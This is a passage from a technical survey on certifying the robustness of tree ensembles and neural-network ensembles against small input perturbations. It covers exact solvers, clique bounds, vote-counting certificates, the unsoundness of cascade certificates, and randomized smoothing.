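Limiting the change to 0.2 instead prevents any allowed input from reaching A4. Setting A1 to 1 requires x₂ < 0.5. This implies x₂ < 0.6, so B3 must also be 1, and the score is 0.5. Without A1, tree A contributes at least 2 and tree B at least −1, so the score is at least 1. No assignment satisfies all the constraints, so the program is infeasible. Because every allowed input corresponds to some assignment, infeasibility proves that no adversarial example exists within the limit. If the program is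 feasible, its solution describes an adversarial example that can be run through the ensemble.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that the objective can be any linear cost, so changes to some features can weigh more than changes to others. Extra constraints can exclude inputs that could never occur, such as a record with two mutually exclusive properties.

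Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare classifiers that distinguish the handwritten digits 2 and 6. Their boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees had a test error of 0.25% and their random forest 0.20%, but on 100 test images these two were the easiest models to fool under all four norms tested. They used heuristic attacks on a neural network and a kernel method, which can make a model look more robust than it is. But they solved the problem exactly for linear classifiers, and those were also harder to fool than the tree ensembles.

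Exact solving can be slow. When Kantchelian and colleagues hardened the boosted ensemble against ℓ0 attacks, the solver had not finished after a day. The hardened ensemble was also easier to fool than the original under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Gerlach and colleagues timed a solver on ordinary forests of 5 to 125 trees. The time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the depth and the number of trees. On their more complex datasets, deeper forests were vulnerable to smaller perturbations. Adding trees had little effect on vulnerability once a forest had enough trees.

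### Cliques of overlapping leaves

A faster method comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, the group that also proposed the four-case splitting heuristic. Each leaf's region is a box, with one interval per feature. Their method discards every leaf whose box the adversary cannot reach, then links two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. In the example this leaves six of the nine possible pairs, with these scores:

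| | B1 (−1) | B2 (1) | B3 (1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (−1) | Impossible | Impossible | 0.5 |
| A2 (2.5) | 1.5 | Impossible | 4 |
| A3 (2) | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |

The lowest possible score is 0.5, so the input is robust at ε = 0.2, although the tree-by-tree bound was −2.

With more trees, one looks for cliques, which are sets of mutually linked leaves, one from each tree. Checking pairs is enough because if every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a common point. This is true of intervals on a line, and a box is an interval on each feature. Each clique is therefore a combination of leaves that some allowed input reaches. For a fixed number of features, the number of cliques is polynomial in the total number of leaves, so the exact check is feasible for data with very few features.

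For larger problems, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups, typically of two to four. They list the possible combinations within each group, take the worst score from each group, and add these scores. The result is at least as tight as the tree-by-tree bound because it excludes conflicts within a group, but it still ignores conflicts between groups. Each combination is a box, so the method can merge groups and repeat. It can stop at any stage with a valid bound, and it reaches the exact answer once all the trees are in one group.

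The table gives the average size of the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that fools a boosted ensemble, with features scaled between 0 and 1. The mixed-integer program gives the exact values, and the clique method gives a lower bound. The robust ensembles use the group's splitting heuristic.

| Dataset | Ordinary: exact / bound | Time per input: exact / bound | Robust: exact / bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 / 0.208 | 0.012 s / 0.001 s | 0.400 / 0.399 |
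| MNIST, ten digits | 0.011 / 0.011 | 367 s / 5.1 s | 0.264 / 0.253 |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 0.0028 / 0.0022 | 68 min / 1.3 s | 0.0084 / 0.0063 |
| Web spam | 0.00076 / 0.0005 | 47 s / 0.4 s | 0.015 / 0.011 |

The bound is usually within about a third of the exact value and takes far less time to compute. Letting the solver use fractions instead of whole numbers also gives a valid bound, but it is much weaker (0.003 for the ordinary digit ensemble) and takes about as long as the exact solution.

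### Ensembles designed for easy checking

Another option is to train an ensemble for which the exact check is easy. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) call an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds that different trees apply to the same feature are more than 2ε apart. An adversary can move each feature only within an interval of width 2ε, so each feature can cross thresholds in at most one tree.

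In their illustration, three trees split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17, and the adversary can change it by up to 2. If the feature's value is 11, the adversary can fool the first tree by lowering the value below 10 or the second by raising it above 12, but it cannot do both. The thresholds 12 and 17 cannot cause such a conflict, because no value is within 2 of both.

In a large-spread ensemble, successful attacks on different trees change different features, so the adversary can combine them. When every tree's vote counts equally, the check finds, for each tree, the smallest perturbation that fools it. If the adversary can fool only a minority of trees, the input is robust. Otherwise, the check selects the majority that needs the smallest perturbations and compares their combined size with ε. The check takes time proportional to the total number of nodes, plus the time to sort the trees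 by perturbation size.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the combined perturbation is the largest of the individual sizes, so the vote is robust exactly when most of its trees are individually robust. Such an ensemble loses one of the main advantages of voting, because it cannot contain trees whose failures require incompatible perturbations.

To train one, Calzavara and colleagues grow a random forest with more trees than they need, choose trees with few conflicts, and push conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. They had to move thresholds because every pair of trees in their original forests broke the spacing condition. The table compares the resulting forests with ordinary ones of the same size (101 trees, each up to six splits deep) at the largest ℓ∞ radius they tested.

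| Dataset | ε | Accuracy: ordinary / large-spread | Robust accuracy: ordinary / large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.015 | 99% / 99% | 62–72% / 94% |
| T-shirts against dresses | 0.015 | 96% / 92% | 50–52% / 89% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% / 88% | 78% / 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% / 85% | 81% / 82% |

The results are given as ranges because SILVA, a verifier for ordinary forests, could not reach a result for some images within a second. It still had no result for 166 of the 4,200 test digits after ten minutes. Checking the large-spread forest on all 4,200 digits took 129 seconds.

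The spacing condition greatly improves robustness on the digits without reducing accuracy. On web spam, it lowers accuracy by nine percentage points and raises robust accuracy by one. The radii are also small. If features range from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 requires gaps of more than 0.6, so at most two trees could split on the same feature.

Boosted trees output scores of different sizes instead of equal votes. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) enforce the spacing by forbidding each new tree to use thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this makes the tree-by-tree bound exact, and adding up the worst reachable leaf of every tree takes linear time. Under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, the problem remains NP-hard because the adversary again has to choose which trees to change, weighing each tree's effect on the score against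 the perturbation it requires. Equal votes avoid this difficulty because the adversary can flip the trees that require the least perturbation until it has a majority.

### Exact certificates for intrusion detection

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) applied the mixed-integer program to detectors of network attacks and found them highly robust. The data are a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a collection of network traffic recorded over five days. Each example uses 82 numbers, such as packet sizes and timings, to describe one flow of traffic between two computers. The detectors were a random forest of 100 trees and an ensemble of 300 trees trained with XGBoost, a boosting library. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless flows.

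The adversary starts from a known attack and tries to make it look harmless. It can alter 42 of the 82 features, mainly those that depend on what its own computer sends and when. It cannot alter the server's responses, the protocol fields or the flags that manage the connection. The limit ε applies to each feature on a standardised logarithmic scale. A change of 0.2 multiplies a typical feature by about 1.9, and a change of 0.5 by about 5, which Zaro describes as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. The program also keeps counts as whole numbers and each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order.

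Zaro ran the exact search on up to 200 flows from each of six attack families, in each of five training runs. At ε = 0.5, the random forest provably detected at least 98.8% of the flows under every allowed perturbation, and the XGBoost ensemble at least 99.3%. The true figures could be as high as 99.3% and 99.7%, because the solver left some flows undecided. At ε = 0.2, the lower bounds were 99.8% and 100.0% after rounding. Across all the runs, the solver found 55 successful evasions and left 49 cases undecided.

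These results differ sharply from those for ordinary trees on other data. An average change of 0.00076 fooled the boosted web-spam ensemble that Chen and colleagues tested, and ordinary trees had a robust error of 89.6% on the digits 2 and 6 with a change of 0.3 to each pixel. Neither of Zaro's detectors had robust training.

The choice of perturbations could explain much of the difference. An adversary attacking an image can change every pixel, but here it cannot change 40 of the features. Zaro suggests that many of the trees' splits use those protected features, but did not verify this. A direct test would be to let the solver change those features too. If certified detection then fell sharply, the protected features would explain the difference.

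The values of ε are not comparable either. Calzavara and colleagues found that ordinary web-spam forests rely partly on features whose values cluster around zero. When such a feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, nearly all its variation may fall within a tiny part of the range, so a change of 0.00076 may be large relative to that variation. Zaro's scale measures each change against the feature's normal variation.

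The detection threshold may help as well. An attacker has to bring a flow's score down to a level that 99% of harmless flows fall below. That level is probably well under the usual cut-off of 0.5, because the detectors separate the two classes almost perfectly.

The program considers some inputs that could not come from real traffic. For example, it does not require bytes per second to equal total bytes divided by duration. The certificates are still valid because they cover every realistic flow within the limits, but some of the 55 evasions may be impossible to carry out.

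The certificates apply only to variations of attacks the detector has trained on. When Zaro left an attack family out of training, average detection of that family fell to 76.2% for the random forest and 40.2% for XGBoost. A new kind of attack can lie far outside the boxes the solver checked.

### Failures that a norm ball misses

A robustness certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input, whereas Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, study a property of the whole input space. An ensemble is sensitive to chosen features, such as race and age, if two inputs that differ only in those features can get scores that differ by more than a set amount. These inputs may be far from all the test data. Deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-hard, and earlier tools stopped after finding one pair.

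Naik and colleagues estimate how common the problem is. The thresholds in an ensemble divide the input space into finitely many cells, and the score is constant within each. For example, two thresholds on each of two features give nine cells. Their tool, XCount, counts the cells whose score can change greatly when only the chosen features change. It splits the count into smaller problems and combines the overlapping results, with a guaranteed limit on the error at a stated level of confidence. They tested it on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees and found that regularisation, which discourages overly complex trees, reduced the count. However, XCount weights all cells equally, regardless of how many real people they contain.

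Checking robustness within a norm ball can also raise false alarms, because any useful classifier must change its answer somewhere. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports 258 robustness violations from checking a boosted ensemble around 2,200 test points. In 35 of these, the training data near the point contained both labels, so a change of answer was reasonable there. In 137, the nearby training examples all had the same label, and in the other 86 there were too few nearby examples to tell.

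One proposed check is to search for glitches, where the output changes and then changes back as one feature rises slightly. For example, a university's model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted chance of cancer dropped sharply and then jumped back up as a measure of cell irregularity rose. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

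Detecting glitches is NP-complete even for trees of depth four, but a mixed-integer program usually completed the search within about an hour and a half for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees. An ensemble without glitches can still be easy to fool. For example, an ensemble whose output never falls as any feature increases has no glitches, but a tiny change can still flip its answer for any input close to the decision boundary.

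## Certifying a vote from the certificates of its members

The exact checks for tree ensembles examine the whole vote at once. Doing so is rarely practical for a vote of large neural networks, but many methods can certify a single network. The voters' certificates are sometimes enough together to certify the vote.

### Counting certified votes

If voters holding more than half of the weight each have a certificate at x for the same label y, then each of them outputs y at every z in U(x). Label y therefore has more than half of the weight at each of these points, so the vote outputs y throughout U(x). The proof does not depend on how the voters got their certificates, so one voter may be a tree with an exact check and another a network with an approximate one.

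With more than two labels, y can win without an outright majority. Let C_j be the total weight of the voters with a certificate for label j, and let N be the weight of the voters with no certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* proves that the vote is robust at x, with label y, if

C_y > C_j + N for every other label j.

For every input in U(x), the voters certified for y still output y, so the weight of y is at least C_y. Any other label j can receive votes only from the voters certified for j and the uncertified voters, so its weight is at most C_j + N. The ensemble therefore outputs y throughout U(x) if C_y > C_j + N for every j ≠ y. With two labels and weights that sum to 1, this condition reduces to C_y > 1/2.

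| Voter | Weight | Output at x | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | cat | yes |
| 2 | 0.20 | dog | yes |
| 3 | 0.20 | fox | yes |
| 4 | 0.15 | cat | yes |
| 5 | 0.15 | cat | no |

Here the vote is robust even though "cat" has a certified weight of only 0.45, less than half, because "dog" and "fox" can each reach only 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The robust margin is at least 0.10. If voter 3 had no certificate, "dog" might reach 0.55 and the rule would certify nothing. A certificate for a wrong label can help because it stops that voter's weight from moving to the strongest rival.

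Certificates often come with a radius. If five equal voters output the same label with certified radii of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the first three are certain to keep that label under any perturbation of size up to 0.3. Three voters are a majority, so the vote has a certified radius of 0.3.

The rule is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input where an allowed perturbation changes the vote, but it is incomplete, meaning that it can fail to certify a robust vote. In the earlier example of three voters that err on different perturbations, the vote is robust, but no voter has a certificate, so N is 1 and the rule certifies nothing. No sound rule that uses only the voters' labels and certificates at x could certify this vote, because three voters that all err on the same perturbation would have the same labels and certificates. The large-spread forests of Calzavara and colleagues are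 an exception under the ℓ∞ norm, where counting robust trees gives the exact answer.

Counting votes can also certify the ensemble's prediction without individual certificates if the adversary can affect only a few voters. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) trains the voters on disjoint subsets of the features, so changing one feature changes at most one vote. If the leading label has 60 votes and the runner-up has 31, changing any 14 features cannot change the prediction, because the leading label still wins 46 to 45 in the worst case.

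Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the counting rule for odd-sized committees of language models. Maloyan also discusses the Condorcet jury theorem, by which a committee becomes more accurate as it grows if its members err independently and are each right more than half the time. The theorem does not by itself establish robustness.

### Why the usual certificate for a cascade is unsound

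A cascade puts several models in a fixed order, each with its own certifier. It outputs the label predicted by the first model that certifies the input, or by the last model if none does. Wong and colleagues built such cascades of neural networks in 2018, training each later network only on the examples that earlier ones could not certify. They counted a cascade as certified at an input if any of its models certified that input.

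*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* proves that this is unsound, even when every model's own certificates are correct. For example, suppose inputs are points on a line and the adversary can move an input by up to 1 in either direction. Model 1 outputs "cat" below 0 and "dog" from 0 upwards, while model 2 switches from "cat" to "dog" at 2.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
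| 0.5 | dog, no certificate | cat, certificate | cat |
| 1.2 | dog, certificate | cat, no certificate | dog |

An input of 0.5 can be perturbed to any value from −0.5 to 1.5. Model 2 outputs "cat" for all of them, so the cascade outputs "cat" and counts as certified. The adversary then moves the input to 1.2. Model 1 outputs "dog" everywhere from 0.2 to 2.2, so it now has a certificate and the cascade outputs "dog". Model 2 still outputs "cat" at 1.2, as its certificate guaranteed, but the cascade no longer uses its answer.

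A vote avoids this problem because every voter takes part at every input, whether or not it has a certificate there. Choosing among certificates is also safe when they all concern one classifier. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification formulas to a single model and keeps the largest radius. This adds almost no computation, since all the formulas reuse the same random samples.

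The 2022 work also includes an attack on cascades. If a model has a certificate at a perturbed input, it must give the same label at the original input, which lies within ε. The attack can therefore ignore models that agree with the cascade on the original input, except the last one, which can decide without a certificate. For each remaining model, it uses PGD to look for a perturbation at which that model has a certificate and no earlier model does. Running the certifiers at every step would be slow, so the attack uses the networks' scores to guide the search instead.

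The table shows results for some of the cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained. The "broken" column gives the share of correctly classified, supposedly certified images for which the attack found a harmful perturbation.

| Cascade | ε | Claimed certified accuracy | Broken | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy of best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small networks | 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% | 95.5% |
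| MNIST, large networks | 0.3 (ℓ∞) | 65.5% | 85.3% | 9.7% | 58.0% |
| MNIST, small networks | 1.58 (ℓ2) | 75.6% | 44.7% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large networks | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, large networks | 36/255 (ℓ2) | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% | 50.3% |

The attack succeeded on some images for all 15 cascades tested, so none of the claimed figures is valid. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* also describes the cascades as almost always less robust than their best single model. Its results support this for MNIST, where the cascade's accuracy under attack was below the best model's certified accuracy in seven of eight cases. In all seven CIFAR-10 cases, the cascade's accuracy under attack was higher than the best model's certified accuracy. Because an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, the CIFAR-10 results don't show whether cascading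 helped or hurt.

Blum and colleagues' cascade for barely robust learners keeps its guarantee because an adversary can make its selective classifiers abstain but cannot change the labels they output. The guarantee bounds the average robust risk but does not certify individual inputs.

### Sound voting in practice

The same work proposes the weighted vote, with the counting rule given above, as a sound replacement for the cascade. How much this can help depends on where the voters' certificates overlap. In the work's thought experiment, three equal voters are each certified and correct on 50 of 100 inputs. If exactly two voters succeed on each of 75 inputs, the vote's certified accuracy is 75%. If all three succeed on the same 50 inputs, it is 50%. If all three succeed on the same 25 inputs and each succeeds alone on 25 others, it falls to 25%.

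In the experiments, the vote never had a higher certified accuracy than the best single model. The table compares equal weights with weights learned by maximizing the counting rule's margin on labelled examples.

| Networks | Best single model | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, trained for a cascade | 95.5% | 0.01% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, trained for a cascade | 52.7% | 18.1% | 52.7% |
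| MNIST, ε = 0.1, trained separately | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, trained separately | 46.4% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

The certificates of networks trained for a cascade barely overlap, because each network learns only from the examples its predecessors could not certify. The learned weights typically put more than 99% of the vote on one network, which amounts to using the best model alone. By contrast, the three networks in each separately trained set differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, and their certificates covered nearly the same images. None of these networks was trained to spread its successes as in the thought experiment, and *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* leaves open how to do that.

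### Choosing weights by a certified margin

The counting rule disregards the perturbations that an uncertified voter classifies correctly. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) avoids this loss by combining more detailed information about each network. Its method, RobBoost, averages the networks' numerical scores instead of counting their labels.

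For each network t, image x and wrong label j, an existing verification method gives a linear lower bound on the correct label's lead over j. For any perturbation Δ in the ball, the lead is at least c_t + L_t·Δ. The number c_t is the bound at the clean image, and the vector L_t describes how the bound changes with each pixel. If the weights are α_t and the adversary has an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the ensemble's lead is at least

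Σ α_t c_t − ε ‖Σ α_t L_t‖₁.

Slopes with opposite signs can cancel inside the ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ when networks are averaged. Suppose two networks both have c = 1, with slopes of (3, 1) and (−2, 2) on two pixels, and ε is 0.3. Each network's bound is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so neither has a certificate. Their average has slopes of (0.5, 1.5) and a bound of 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4, which certifies the image against label j. The average has a better bound because lowering the first pixel hurts the first network but helps the second, so no single change to that pixel is worst for both.

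Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would multiply its lead by ten without making it more robust, so RobBoost first rescales each network by its average c. It then looks for weights that minimise

Σ over images and wrong labels of max(1 − certified lead, 0).

It adjusts one weight at a time and scales the others so that all the weights still add up to 1. Two or three passes were enough.

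Before this search, the method drops every case in which no network has a positive bound. An ensemble can still help in such cases, as the two-network example shows, although the stated reason for dropping them is that it cannot. Dropping them does not invalidate any certificate, but it may lead to worse weights. At a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this step removed 14% of the cases.

The experiments used 12 small networks for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, all trained with a certified method. The table gives the verified error, which is the share of test images that are misclassified or lack a certificate.

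| Dataset | ε | Equal weights | RobBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 4.56% | 4.47% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 13.66% | 12.58% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 38.60% | 36.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 51.68% | 49.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 74.50% | 74.27% |

Choosing the weights lowered the verified error by at most about two percentage points, and the ordinary error fell or stayed the same. But the reported figures are all multiples of 1/256, so they probably come from only 256 images, which is too few to show small differences.

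Comparing a weighted ensemble with its best member is more informative than comparing it with an equally weighted ensemble. In a second test, RobBoost combined five networks of the same design, each trained on a random 80% of the pixels. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best network had a verified error of 42.98%, and RobBoost had 42.84%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the corresponding errors were 54.73% and 53.61%.

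Training the networks one after another, each to improve the certified lead of the whole ensemble, worked better on MNIST. Verified error at ε = 0.3 fell from 39.8% with one network to 34.6%, and most of the gain came from the first two or three networks. This error was still far above the best results of 2019. The boosted trees of Andriushchenko and Hein had a certified error of at most 15.8% on MNIST at the same radius, and came within half a percentage point of RobBoost on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

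### When an average can beat its members

Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying Ensembles*, asked when averaging can give a larger certificate than the members have. They studied ensembles that average their members' confidences in each label, where each member's confidences add up to 1. The results do not apply directly to votes on labels, because a vote and an average can give different outputs. For example, if two classifiers give "cat" a confidence of 0.55 and "dog" 0.45, and a third gives "dog" 0.95, the vote outputs "cat" but the average outputs "dog".

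Their starting point is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change. If no confidence changes by more than L per unit of distance, and the top label leads the second by a gap r, the prediction cannot change within a distance of r/(2L). Petrov and colleagues replace the single number L with the set S of all the gradients the function can have. S-Lipschitz continuity means that, for every starting point x and change δ,

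f(x + δ) − f(x) ≤ max over s in S of s·δ.

This method tracks direction as well as speed. It applies to the difference between another label's confidence and the top label's. If a change δ to the input can raise that difference by at most the top label's lead, r, the other label cannot overtake the top label.

In one of the paper's examples, the top label leads by 0.2 at x = 2 on a line. The two labels' confidences rise with x at rates of up to 1.1 and 1.3, so an ordinary Lipschitz certificate has a radius of only 0.2/(1.1 + 1.3), or about 0.08. But the confidences rise and level off together, so the lead shrinks at a constant rate of only 0.2 as x increases. The new certificate therefore covers moves of up to 1 to the right and any distance to the left.

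An ensemble's certificate can include every perturbation that at least one member certifies, plus others, or it can miss some that all the members certify. Often it lies between these extremes. If the members have the same gradient set S, only the gaps matter, as these pairs of classifiers with three labels show.

| Classifier A | Classifier B | Average | Gaps of A and B | Gap of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
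| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 |

The first pair agrees on the top label but has different runners-up, and averaging doubles the gap. The second pair agrees on both, so the average's gap must lie between the members' gaps. The third pair disagrees on the top label, and averaging removes all robustness.

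The possible gain shrinks as the members improve. A classifier with gap r has a top confidence of at most (1 + r)/2, because the top two confidences cannot add up to more than 1. If r is the largest gap among the members, the average's top confidence is also at most (1 + r)/2. At least (1 − r)/2 is then left for the other K − 1 labels, and one of them must get an equal share or more. The average's gap is therefore at most

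(1 + r)/2 − (1 − r) / (2(K − 1)).

With ten labels, averaging could raise a best gap of 0.2 to 0.56, but a best gap of 0.8 only to 0.89.

If all members have the same top label, their weighted average certifies at least every perturbation that they all certify, even if their gradient sets differ. This is because, for each rival label, the ensemble's lead is the weighted average of the members' leads, and a perturbation can reduce it by at most the same average of the largest possible reductions in the members' leads. But the ensemble cannot correct the members' mistakes on inputs where they all agree.

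Petrov and colleagues tested three ensembles of six networks on CIFAR-10 and one ensemble of three networks on ImageNet. They first gave each network a known Lipschitz bound by averaging its outputs over random noise. The ensemble average had a larger gap than its best member on none of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and on only 7 of the 500 ImageNet images. It had a smaller gap than its worst member on 3% to 4% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the ImageNet images. On one photograph, six networks split between "horse" and "deer", and the average had a gap of 0.007, while the smallest gap of any single network was 0.09.

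These comparisons do not measure whether the predictions were correct. A small gap is appropriate for a photograph that a person might also find ambiguous, and a network can give a wrong label with a large gap.

The theory compares whole sets of perturbations, so it can also classify a useful improvement as inconclusive. In the RobBoost example with two networks, the average certifies a ball of radius 0.3 that neither network certifies in full. Every perturbation in that ball is harmless to at least one network, so the average certifies nothing outside the two networks' combined sets. Yet only the average is robust against an adversary limited to that ball.

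Petrov and colleagues added noise to each network separately and then averaged, but they cite earlier work in which averaging first and adding noise afterwards gave stronger certificates. Newer ensembles also rely on noise. *CEAR* (2026), for example, combines five networks, each trained on a teacher network's outputs softened by a different amount. It reports a certified accuracy of 51% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, higher than that of a single smoothed network or an earlier smoothed ensemble.

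## Certificates from random noise for votes of neural networks and stumps

The certificates described so far depend on a classifier's internal structure, such as the thresholds of its trees or the slopes of its scores. For large neural networks, they are often too weak or too slow to compute. Randomized smoothing instead treats the network as a black box. It outputs the label that the network assigns most often to noisy copies of an input, so it is itself a majority vote. When an ensemble replaces the network, its members also vote on the label of each copy.

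### The certified radius

Let F be the base classifier, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. The smoothed classifier G outputs the label that F is most likely to give to such a noisy copy. Write pA for the probability of this label and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that G outputs the same label at every point whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

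R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5, about 1 at 0.84 and about 2 at 0.98.

The theorem holds because moving x moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and after a small move the old and new clouds largely overlap. A classifier that outputs "cat" on most of the old cloud must therefore output "cat" on much of the new one. With two labels, the worst case is a base classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement. If it outputs "cat" for a share pA of the copies, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x, and "cat" keeps its majority until x reaches the boundary. With any other base classifier that has the same pA, "cat" keeps its majority for at least that distance.

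With two labels, pB is 1 − pA and the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.42 if pA is 0.80, and 0.82 if pA is 0.95.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the standard procedure estimates it by sampling. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, use the usual settings:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
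2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above 1/2, output the candidate with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the first sample picked the candidate, so counting the same copies again would favour it.

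Unlike a certificate for a tree ensemble, a certificate from random noise can be wrong, with a probability of at most 0.1% for each input. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, this allows up to ten wrong certificates on average. A certificate is wrong if its radius is larger than the true pA justifies, though the prediction may still be robust within that radius.

The procedure also replaces pB with 1 − pA, which understates the certified radius somewhat when there are many labels. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.60 and the runner-up's probability pB is 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38, but the simplified one gives 0.13.

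The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5, no input can have a certified radius above 1.9, and a million copies would raise this limit only to about 2.2.

### Averaging networks before the noisy vote

The certified radius is large only if the base classifier outputs the same label for nearly all noisy copies. If three networks each label 80% of the copies correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct on 89.6% of the copies, which raises the radius at σ = 0.5 from 0.42 to 0.63. This gain requires taking the vote on each copy before counting labels. Counting each network's labels separately and then averaging the three frequencies would leave the correct label at 80%.

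Noisy copies play the same part here as the perturbations a, b and c in the earlier table of three voters.

Horváth and colleagues average the networks' numerical scores instead of counting their labels. They treat the correct label's lead over a rival as a random quantity, which varies with the noise and with the random choices made in training. Suppose each of k networks has a lead with variance v, and the leads of any two networks have covariance ζv, where ζ is between 0 and 1. The variance of the sum contains k terms of v and k(k − 1) terms of ζv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average, and relative to a single network it is

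(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

This ratio falls towards ζ as k grows, so correlation between the networks limits how far averaging can reduce it. The same formula applies to the noise and the training randomness, each with its own ζ.

If there are two labels and the lead is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, then pA is Φ(m/s) and the radius is σm/s. Averaging leaves m unchanged and lowers s, so the radius grows. To raise pA from 0.80 to 0.95, and the radius from 0.42 to 0.82, averaging must reduce the variance to 26% of its original value. Four uncorrelated networks would achieve this. With ζ = 0.2 it would take 13 networks, and with ζ = 0.3 no number would be enough.

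All of this assumes that m is positive. If the networks on average prefer a wrong label, averaging makes the ensemble choose that label more consistently.

Horváth and colleagues compared this model with the behaviour of 50 small networks that differed only in their random seeds. The model fitted very well at σ = 0.25 and somewhat less well at σ = 1. In one example close to a decision boundary, going from one network to 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Classifying 50 times as many noisy copies with one network raised the radius by only 28%, because extra samples improve the estimate of pA but do not change pA itself.

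### What averaging costs

With ten networks and the usual settings, certifying one image takes about a million network evaluations. Horváth and colleagues reduce this in two ways.

First, if the user only needs to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius, the procedure can work in stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 noisy copies. It stops as soon as a stage either certifies the radius or shows that certification is very unlikely. Each stage could produce a false certificate, so each needs 99.975% confidence to keep the overall confidence at 99.9%.

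Second, the ensemble can stop early on each noisy copy. If the first five of ten networks agree on the copy's label, the other five do not run. The theorem still applies because this rule defines a slightly different base classifier.

On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, the two shortcuts together cut certification time by a factor of 24 without lowering certified accuracy. With them, certifying the ensemble of ten takes less than half as long as certifying one network with the standard procedure. The savings are largest at small radii, where a few hundred copies are often enough to reach a decision.

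Most of the improvement comes from the first three to five networks. Three 20-layer networks had a larger average certified radius than one 110-layer network trained in the same way, though together they had only 47% as many parameters.

### Learned weights

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, learn a weight for each network instead of weighting them all equally. Their method, SWEEN, trains the networks, freezes them, and then chooses the weights that minimise the ensemble's loss on noisy images. For three networks, choosing the weights took about 90 seconds, after 34 hours of training.

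They prove that with enough randomly drawn networks, some weighting of them comes within ε of the best average robustness in a very broad class of mixtures. The number of networks needed grows like 1/ε⁴, so ε = 0.1 could require about 10,000, while their ensembles have three to eight. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a gain from ensembles this small, and the evidence for one is experimental.

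The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with noise σ = 0.5 and radius R = 1.0 throughout. For SWEEN, the "one network" column shows the accuracy of the ensemble's best member.

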